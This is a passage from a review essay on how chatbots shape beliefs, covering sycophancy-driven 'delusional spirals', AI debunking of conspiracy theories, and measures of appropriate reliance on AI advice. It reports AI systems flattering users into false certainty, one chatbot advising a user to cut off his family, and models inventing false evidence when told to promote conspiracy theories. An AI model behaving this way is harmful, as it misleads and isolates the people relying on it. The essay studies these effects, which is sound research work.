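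Batista and Griffiths prove that on average such exchanges leave people's beliefs where they started. The proof assumes that people state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so a user who is 60% sure of a claim asserts it 60% of the time and denies it 40% of the time. Suppose that 75% of examples would favour the claim if it were true, and 25% if it were false. The chatbot gives this user a favourable example with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, which raises her belief to 82%. Otherwise it gives her an unfavourable example, which lowers her belief to 33%. Her average belief afterwards is 0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 0.333 = 0.60.

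This calculation doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. With honestly drawn examples, her average belief would rise to 70% if the claim were true and fall to 45% if it were false. With the sycophantic chatbot, it stays at 60% in both cases.

Individual people nevertheless become more certain. Each example makes a person more likely to state the hypothesis it supports, and so more likely to receive another example of the same kind. If the exchange continues long enough, about 60% of people who start out 60% confident that a claim is true will become almost certain that it is true, and the other 40% almost certain that it is false. This happens even without confirmation bias or wishful thinking, when people's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are typical.

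Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and then received a new sequence from GPT-5.1-Chat. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

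| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed that the rule was "increases by 2" might be shown 8-10-12 by a chatbot instructed to fit her guess. That sequence obeys the true rule, which allows any even numbers, so the chatbot has told her nothing false. But few sequences of even numbers rise in steps of two, so if she thinks the sequence is typical, she has good reason to become surer of her guess. A sequence chosen at random from those the rule allows would probably have shown her that she was wrong.

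The default chatbot produced about the same results as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, so this experiment is stronger evidence about ordinary chatbot behaviour than the political experiments are. But the default chatbot's results may not reflect a tendency to please users, because, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that illustrate it. They also tested a chatbot instructed to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, so praise alone does not seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result.

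The difference in discovery rates between participants shown sequences that fitted their guesses and those shown sequences that contradicted them could be due to chance. The comparison of final confidence is also uncertain, because 16% of participants in the random group never gave a rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The puzzle was abstract, little was at stake, and participants could not test their own sequences.

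### Does it help to know about sycophancy?

Batista and Griffiths assume that every reply fits the user's hypothesis and that the user never suspects this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) relax both assumptions in a computer model, with no human participants. They wanted to explain why some people had reportedly become convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

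In each round of the simulation, a user states an opinion on a claim, and a chatbot has two relevant facts, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports her opinion, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user starts undecided and treats every reply as a randomly chosen fact, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12, she is more than 99% sure of something false, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

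They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were more common even when π was 10%, and they happened in half of all conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. That rate agrees with Batista and Griffiths' result, since users who start at 50% are equally likely to end up certain of the truth or of the falsehood. A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer spirals than one that made things up to please the user.

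Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is roughly 50% to 70% in real models, based on tests that Aaron Fanous and others published in 2025. This estimate may be too high because, as Iyer explains, those tests counted a model as sycophantic whenever it gave in to a user's objection, even if it replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Batista and Griffiths report that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

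Making the chatbot truthful reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. If the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts. Both count against the false view 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot can support it the other 64% of the time. With ten facts to choose from, it could do so more than 99% of the time. Chatbots in practice have many facts to choose from, so the simulation may overstate how well truthfulness protects users.

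Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 10% and 50% they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values, the user noticed the sycophancy and stopped relying on the replies. It was harder for her to detect when the chatbot used only true facts.

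The remaining risk to this informed user is small. She can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. If it happened more often, she would be wrong more than 1% of the time when she was 99% sure, which can't be true of someone who reasons correctly from correct assumptions. Chandra and colleagues reply that so many people use chatbots that even a slight increase in risk could harm many of them.

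Real users may get less protection from knowing about sycophancy than the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. But the simulated user has no other source of information, whereas most people can ask someone else. Torres had fewer people to ask because he had cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

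## Can an AI change a belief that people want to keep?

A chatbot that agrees with its user leaves mistaken beliefs unchanged or strengthens them. Researchers have also instructed chatbots to argue against such beliefs, mostly conspiracy theories. These seem hard to change. Many psychologists think that believing a conspiracy theory satisfies a need, such as to feel secure or special, and that believers therefore ignore evidence against it.

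### Conversations with believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe it for different reasons. A leaflet can't answer all of those reasons, but a language model can reply to the ones a person gives.

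In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. They then had a three-round conversation with the model that took about eight minutes. For a randomly chosen majority, the model read the participant's reasons and argued against the theory. For the rest, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants rated the theory again.

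| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after the AI argued against the theory | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief after an unrelated conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference on the 100-point scale | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant return toward their old beliefs. Even if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original rating, the average reduction would still have been 12.7 points.

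These are large changes for an eight-minute conversation, but most people still believed their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who heard the AI's case ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of those who didn't hear it. Someone whose belief drops from 80% to 63%, about the average change, has lowered her odds from 4 to 1 to 1.7 to 1. She is treating the AI's case as only 2.3 times more probable if the theory is false than if it is true. The case against a faked moon landing is far stronger than that. Participants may have had reasons to doubt the AI, but many probably changed their beliefs too little, as people did in the bookbag experiments.

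Costello and colleagues think their results count against theories that explain conspiracy beliefs mainly by psychological needs. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton disagrees. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food ("You eat it, but you’re still hungry") and says the needs that drew people to these beliefs remain.

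The experiments can't settle this, because nobody measured how much participants wanted their theory to be true. The nearest measure is how important people said the theory was to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, the conversation reduced belief by only 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The reduction could be small because these people wanted to keep the belief, or because they had collected more evidence for it.

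People can also want to keep a belief and still respond to evidence. In Kunda's account, people keep a welcome conclusion only while they can justify it, and an AI that rebuts their particular reasons makes it harder to justify. The model mostly offered other explanations for the events, and corrections of the false report about the warehouse fire likewise worked better when they gave another cause.

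### Corrections and repetitions

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive, updated in September 2026, lists 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, slightly fewer than before. The average reduction is still about 20%. The table above uses the original analysis, so some of its figures may change slightly.

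The researchers did the corrected analysis themselves, which makes independent replications more valuable. Brendan Nyhan, who earlier reported the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

The method has also worked on beliefs closely tied to identity and prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory substantially reduced belief compared with two control conditions. Participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

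Chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories less when little was yet known about the event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the study, for which the researchers recruited 1,514 believers shortly after the events and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Talking with the chatbot about the theory reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. A fact sheet with 15 pieces of information was only a fifth to a seventh as effective, which supports the idea that it helps to respond to a person's own reasons. When facts were scarce, the chatbot relied more on warning people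 against jumping to conclusions.

Results from people who seek out such a chatbot are harder to interpret. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from visitors to a public website offering the same kind of conversation. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The website had no control group, so the 17% are not good evidence of a backfire effect. Some visitors were probably joking, and the most common response was 100% certainty both before and after. Visitors were also unusually well educated, and about a third refused to let researchers use their data, so the people most suspicious of researchers may be missing.

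### Is it the facts, the tone or the machine?

A conversation with an AI combines facts with politeness, attention and perhaps an appearance of neutrality. To find out which of these matters, *Just the facts* gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. Belief still fell when the AI kept its answers short, when it offered information without trying to persuade, and when participants knew it was meant to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the AI was told to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

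This is good evidence that charm alone doesn't change people's minds. But each version had only about 160 participants, so the version without evidence may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. In the same study, people also changed their minds more when the AI used arguments based on reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker, because the AI chose its arguments in response to each person and may have given more reasons to people who were open to them.

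People can also become less certain without hearing any new facts. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot encouraged believers to think about what was uncertain in their theory. Their conviction weakened, but so did that of people who completed a reflection task without the chatbot. So even if facts produce most of the effect in the debunking conversations, they may not be the only thing that can shift such a belief.

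The idea that people listen because the adviser is a machine has less support. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had an AI model argue with 955 people against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs they held. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert, and varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Belief fell in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) go further in the title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, claiming that chatbots succeed "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

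### Warnings that the AI is biased

Whose side people think an adviser is on may matter more than whether they think it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this in the United States between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. In it, 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, about an economic belief they held.

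All the beliefs contradicted the consensus of mainstream academic economists. They included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. The researchers told the model to persuade each participant of the economists' view in three rounds, without deceiving them.

Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, such as donations linking him to that party. It also included a photograph of him with one of the party's leaders. Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4.

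| What participants read first | Average change in agreement | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | |
| Warning about the training data | −0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning, with information about Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

The confidence interval for the 28% is 16% to 40%. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34% of those who read no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning. A fourth group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, which did not mention a party. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one.

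One could defend the participants. Although the researchers used only factual information, a source that selects its arguments to favour one side deserves less weight than an impartial one. People who read the stronger warning still changed their views nearly three quarters as much as people who read no warning. They also wrote longer and more argumentative replies, and were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this resembles motivated reasoning, but a careful person might also question a source more closely after learning that it could be biased.

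Another result suggests that the warnings worked partly as an excuse. They still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took into account whether a person's mistaken belief fitted their party's position. This looks more like general distrust than a correction for a particular bias. If a Democrat believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, a view more common among Republicans, learning that ChatGPT leans right should make her more impressed when it contradicts her, since a right-leaning source has little reason to do so. The analysis depends on smaller groups than the main result, so it is only suggestive.

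People who resisted ended up less accurate by the economists' standard, although participants had no easy way to check what economists think. The standard also isn't purely factual in every case. One statement was that the federal government should cut its spending when it faces financial difficulties, as a household must. Someone could reject the economists' answer because she has different priorities for government.

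It is hard to tell whether the resistance was healthy, mainly because ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view. Healthy caution would mainly reduce the influence of bad arguments, while an excuse to keep a belief would reduce the influence of good ones just as much. To tell which it was, researchers would have to give the same warnings before conversations in which the AI argued for a mistaken belief.

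### Persuasion and response to evidence

The debunking experiments share this limitation. Their AIs almost always argued against false beliefs, so a person who accepted anything a fluent chatbot wrote would have seemed open to evidence.

Persuasion is any change of belief that an argument causes, whereas a response to evidence is a change that depends on how strong the evidence is and which way it points. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in the 2024 experiments as true. Participants' beliefs therefore became more accurate when the claims they heard were almost all true, but this doesn't show that they could have recognised false ones.

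Experiments in which the AI argued for falsehoods suggest that people often can't. An earlier section described how GPT-4o persuaded people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to believe it more. Costello and colleagues found that this effect was about as large as that of arguing against the theory. People even rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it supported the theory, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8. In a further experiment, with 1,272 people, the researchers used newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence:

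| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When instructed to support the theory, a fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A model's own behaviour can thus protect people from falsehoods they would not have detected themselves.

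The truth did have an advantage in some results. In the first experiment with GPT-4o, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and arguments against the theory changed what they were willing to share much more than arguments for it did. People may therefore be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe.

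In the most informative experiment, which had 818 participants, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, whether it argued for or against the theory. Its arguments against the theory were about as effective as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points. Its arguments for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when it could lie. This was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. But even when it followed the instructions, its arguments for the theory had only 64% of their earlier effect.

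The content of the arguments mattered. When the AI could no longer invent facts, its case for a falsehood became weaker and convinced people less. They seem to respond to how strong the evidence looks, without being able to tell during the conversation whether it is real. This is reasonable, since a forged document should change a sensible person's mind as much as a genuine one if there is no reason to suspect it. But it means the accuracy of their beliefs depends largely on whether the AI is honest.

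Restricting the AI to true claims doesn't remove the danger entirely, because it can still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as a sycophantic chatbot might. Across the three experiments with GPT-4o, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief in the theory by 5 to 12 points.

### How to separate the two

An experiment could measure persuasion and response to evidence separately by randomly varying which side an AI argues for and how strong its evidence is. Its messages would need the same length, tone and number of claims throughout. The exponent c from the bookbag experiments can describe how strongly people respond to the evidence. A second number, k, can describe how far people move toward the AI's side merely because it is arguing. When the AI argues against a claim:

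posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^c / k

When the AI argues for the claim, people multiply by k instead of dividing. For someone who follows Bayes' rule and gives no extra weight to the fact that the AI is arguing, c and k are both 1. For someone who is persuaded regardless of the evidence, c is 0 and k is above 1.

Suppose a woman is 80% sure of a theory. A strong case against it contains evidence that is ten times as probable if the theory is false as if it is true, and a weak case contains evidence that is only twice as probable. The table shows how sure she would be of the theory after each case.

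| | Strong case | Weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to evidence (c = 1, k = 1) | 29% | 67% |
| Responds only to being argued with (c = 0, k = 4) | 50% | 50% |
| Responds to both (c = ½, k = 2) | 39% | 59% |

If an experimenter used only the strong case, the participant's belief would fall in all three rows, and the experimenter could not tell the rows apart. The difference between the two cases shows how much the participant responds to the evidence.

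The difficulty is knowing the likelihood ratios of real evidence. Researchers could ask independent experts to estimate them, or use invented cases in which they control how the evidence arises, as with the poker chips. They would also need to include true claims, so that a person who just gives in to the AI is wrong as often as she is right. The 2024 experiments included a few by accident, because 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's programme of experiments on people. The AI did not reduce belief in these conspiracies, and its effect differed significantly from its effect on belief in the false ones. But this group was very small, and the model may not have argued against the true claims.

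None of the conversation experiments randomly varied whether people wanted the belief to be true. If an experiment did, a lower c among people who wanted it to be true would show that this desire had weakened their response to evidence.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

Another approach is to have two AIs argue against each other. If they are equally persuasive, their influence should roughly cancel out, giving the evidence more chance to decide the result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They assessed factual claims about the disease after hearing either a debate between two AIs or advice from a single AI. The researchers selected 121 difficult claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific journal articles, so each had a recorded correct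 answer.

Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate between AIs than after hearing from one adviser. The improvement was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. The judges heard both sides and the researchers scored them against known answers, so this result is a better sign that people were responding to evidence than a fall in belief after a one-sided conversation. But a debate can favour whichever AI argues more skilfully, and the true side may be easier to argue well.

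Debate made both groups of judges more accurate, so strong prior beliefs did not make them immune to good arguments. Mainstream judges gained about three times as much, however, so debate could make both sides more accurate and still leave them further apart. Sceptics may have gained less because they wanted to keep their view, or because they sincerely doubted medical research. Asking judges beforehand how reliable they consider medical journals would help to separate these explanations.

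## How can one tell whether reliance on an AI is appropriate?

Researchers could score the judges in the COVID-19 debates because experts had already checked each claim. Many studies of AI advice instead report how much people trust an AI or how often they agree with it. Neither measures whether people follow the AI when they should.

### Why average trust and agreement mislead

Trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Satisfaction can also be misleading. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people choosing cars were more satisfied with a search tool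 based on a language model even when it made their decisions less accurate.

A higher average trust rating would not be better or worse in itself, even if ratings predicted behaviour perfectly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people who trusted an AI more were more likely to accept both its corrections and its mistakes.

Average agreement has the same problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from gpt-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was high made people agree with it more but did not reliably make them more accurate. Agreement also includes people who would have given the same answer without the model, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

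### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an AI says 600 km, and she changes her answer to 450 km. Her weight of advice is (450 − 400)/(600 − 400), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If the advice matches her first answer, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure how the AI's agreement affects her.

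An average weight can hide large differences between people. The average is 0.25 if everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, but also if one person in four adopts the advice completely and the others ignore it.

The formula also doesn't include the true distance. If the cities are 620 km apart, she moved too little, and if they are 390 km apart, she should not have moved at all. Over many questions, however, a researcher can work out what weight would have served her best. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises her average squared error is

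(her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²]

If a person's estimates are typically wrong by 100 km and the AI's by 50 km, the best weight to put on the AI's estimate is 100²/(100² + 50²), or 0.8. In older research on human advice, people typically gave the advice a weight of about a third. On the same assumptions, that weight is right only when the adviser is less accurate than the person advised.

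### Two rates for yes-or-no questions

For questions with two possible answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates. Both require a judge-advisor design.

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she keeps her own answer.

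Suppose a woman and an AI each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the woman is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. Alone, she gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. The table shows her final score for different ways of responding to disagreement, assuming she keeps every answer the AI agrees with.

| What she does when they disagree | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct answers |
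|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Switches half the time, whoever is right | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Switches in 80% of cases where the AI is right and 30% where it is wrong | 80% | 70% | 83 |

In the last row, she gains 16 of the 20 cases that only the AI had right and keeps 7 of the 10 that only she had right, so her score is 60 + 16 + 7 = 83. She does better than the AI because the 7 right answers she keeps outnumber the 4 right answers she rejects from the AI. Schemmer and colleagues use this stricter standard, and call reliance appropriate only if the final answers are more accurate than either the person's or the AI's alone.

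Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together. The researchers asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. They chose reviews on which the classifier was right half the time. Among 100 people who received its advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%.

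People rejected 72% of the wrong advice and 70% of the right advice, so they were about equally likely to reject the AI whether it was right or wrong. The 72% therefore doesn't show that people could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that they could. They acknowledge that having to answer first may have contributed to this pattern of rejection.

### What the rates leave out

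The two rates cover only the 30 cases in which the woman and the AI disagree. They agree in the other 70, but in 10 of those both are wrong, and the AI falsely confirms her answer, as it did when it reinforced pathologists' mistakes. Even if she resolves every disagreement correctly, she can't get more than 90 cases right unless something else makes her question an answer the AI shares.

Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because a person who keeps an answer the AI agrees with might be relying on the AI or on herself. That is sensible for measuring switches, but the AI's agreement can still affect how sure she feels, as it did in the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues. Researchers can check this by asking how sure she is. She is right in 60 of the 70 cases where she and the AI agree, so she should on average be about 86% sure of those answers. If she is 95% sure, the AI's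 agreement has made her overconfident, which neither rate would show.

Overconfidence matters most when the user could have checked the answer elsewhere. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning. They agreed with it no more than other participants did, but they did less checking through web searches and links. A study that recorded only agreement would have missed this. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, while few measured whether people doubted an answer or tried to verify it.

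### Telling good advice from bad

A person might have a high relative AI reliance because she recognises good advice or because she accepts almost any advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where a person and an AI disagree. H is the share of right advice that she follows, which is the same as relative AI reliance, and F is the share of wrong advice that she follows, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Then

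d′ = z(H) − z(F)

b = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. d′ measures how well she tells right advice from wrong, and it is 0 if she follows both equally often. b measures her general reluctance to accept advice, and it is positive if she tends to reject it and negative if she tends to accept it.

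The woman who scored 83 has a d′ of 1.37 and a b of −0.16. The next table shows how her score would change if only one of these numbers changed.

| | d′ | b | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.37 | −0.16 | 80% | 30% | 83.0 |
| More willing to accept advice | 1.37 | −0.50 | 88% | 43% | 83.4 |
| More reluctant | 1.37 | 0.50 | 57% | 12% | 80.3 |
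| Better at telling advice apart | 2.00 | −0.16 | 88% | 20% | 85.5 |

Being more willing to accept the AI's advice helps her slightly, because it is right in two thirds of their disagreements. But she can gain little more that way, so any large improvement has to come from distinguishing right advice from wrong.

A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the score counts every good decision equally, it can rise just because people follow a usually correct AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. A single score can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*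 (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The advisers ranged from the classifier in a 2019 study of hotel reviews to ChatGPT 3.5 in a 2024 study of news headlines. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a b of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to take advice at all.

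By the same calculation, Jones and colleagues' participants, who argued with GPT-4.5, had a d′ of about 0.9 and a b of about −0.4 when they received no feedback. They were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but much more willing to accept advice of either kind. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that the same remedy would not suit both groups.

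### Which of the two does prior belief disturb?

The best evidence comes from studies of political claims that did not involve AI. It suggests that prior belief mainly affects how readily people accept a claim. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their ideology, but ideology had no clear effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that people were slightly better at judging politicians' statements that fitted their views, but the effect of this fit on their general readiness to believe was about eight times as large.

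If the same is true of AI advice, people would accept too much of what they agree with and too little of what they don't, but would still notice weak arguments about as well as before. Nobody has shown this directly.

Some of this shift is also reasonable, because a stronger prior belief should take stronger evidence to overturn. A change in b is therefore a bias only if it is larger than the person's reasons for the belief can justify.

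### How much does each mistake cost?

Both rates give every mistake equal weight and depend on how decisions turned out. A person who rejects advice that was 51% likely to be right has lost almost nothing, even if the advice turns out to be right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case.

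Suppose the 100 cases are photographs of skin marks, and the woman must say whether each mark needs a biopsy. Of the 30 disagreements, 20 involve sharp photographs, and the AI is right in 18 of them. The other 10 involve blurred photographs, and the AI is right in only 2. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp photographs and the woman on blurred ones. Adding the 60 cases where the two agree and are right, it gets 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 cases right.

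Guo and colleagues then ask what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Any amount by which her score falls below 86 is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap, between her score and the real person's, is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

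| What the woman does when they disagree | Correct answers | Best possible if she follows the AI as often | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 70 | 70 | 16 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Switches half the time, whoever is right | 75 | 82 | 4 | 7 |
| Switches in 80% of cases where the AI is right and 30% where it is wrong | 83 | 85.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

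The losses here are numbers of correct answers. To make experiments easier to compare, Guo and colleagues also divide these losses by the most that combining the two judgments could add to the better one alone. Here, that is 86 − 80 = 6.

Separating the loss from following an AI too often from the loss from following it on the wrong questions can change how an experiment is interpreted. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the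 AI less would therefore have helped little.

They also reanalysed a 2019 study that used the hotel-review classifier. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also consulting them. An experiment like that can't show much about whether people and AI complement each other.

The method depends on estimating what the ideal decision-maker could know. When every case is different, as with written reviews, a researcher who treats each outcome as predictable will set the standard too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. Their framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not yet apply to numerical estimates.

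### When nobody knows the right answer

Apart from weight of advice, all these measures require known right answers. Researchers have them for film trivia and logic puzzles, and can get them for skin marks from a biopsy. Even then, they must decide how to score answers. In the headline study, ChatGPT 3.5 said it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. This put its accuracy at 52%, although it had correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

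Appropriate reliance is much harder to judge on contested questions, because nobody can look up who was to blame for a quarrel or whether a country should admit more immigrants. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. People also tend to care most about which answer wins on these questions, so researchers are least able to score reliance where motivated reasoning is likely to be strongest.

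One solution is to test factual claims within a contested subject, as the COVID-19 experiment did. Another is to ask for predictions that events will settle within a few months. Both provide right answers for judging reliance, but neither covers disagreements about values, and people may not accept the experts who decide which claims are true.

Researchers can also look for bias without knowing who is right. They can compare how people respond to equally good arguments for welcome and unwelcome conclusions, or use the expected-belief test. These methods can show that people treat advice differently depending on its conclusion, but not how much weight the advice deserved.

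## What helps people rely on an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Anything that makes people ignore an AI more often will reduce overreliance, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes. A good intervention has to reduce people's use of wrong advice more than their use of right advice.

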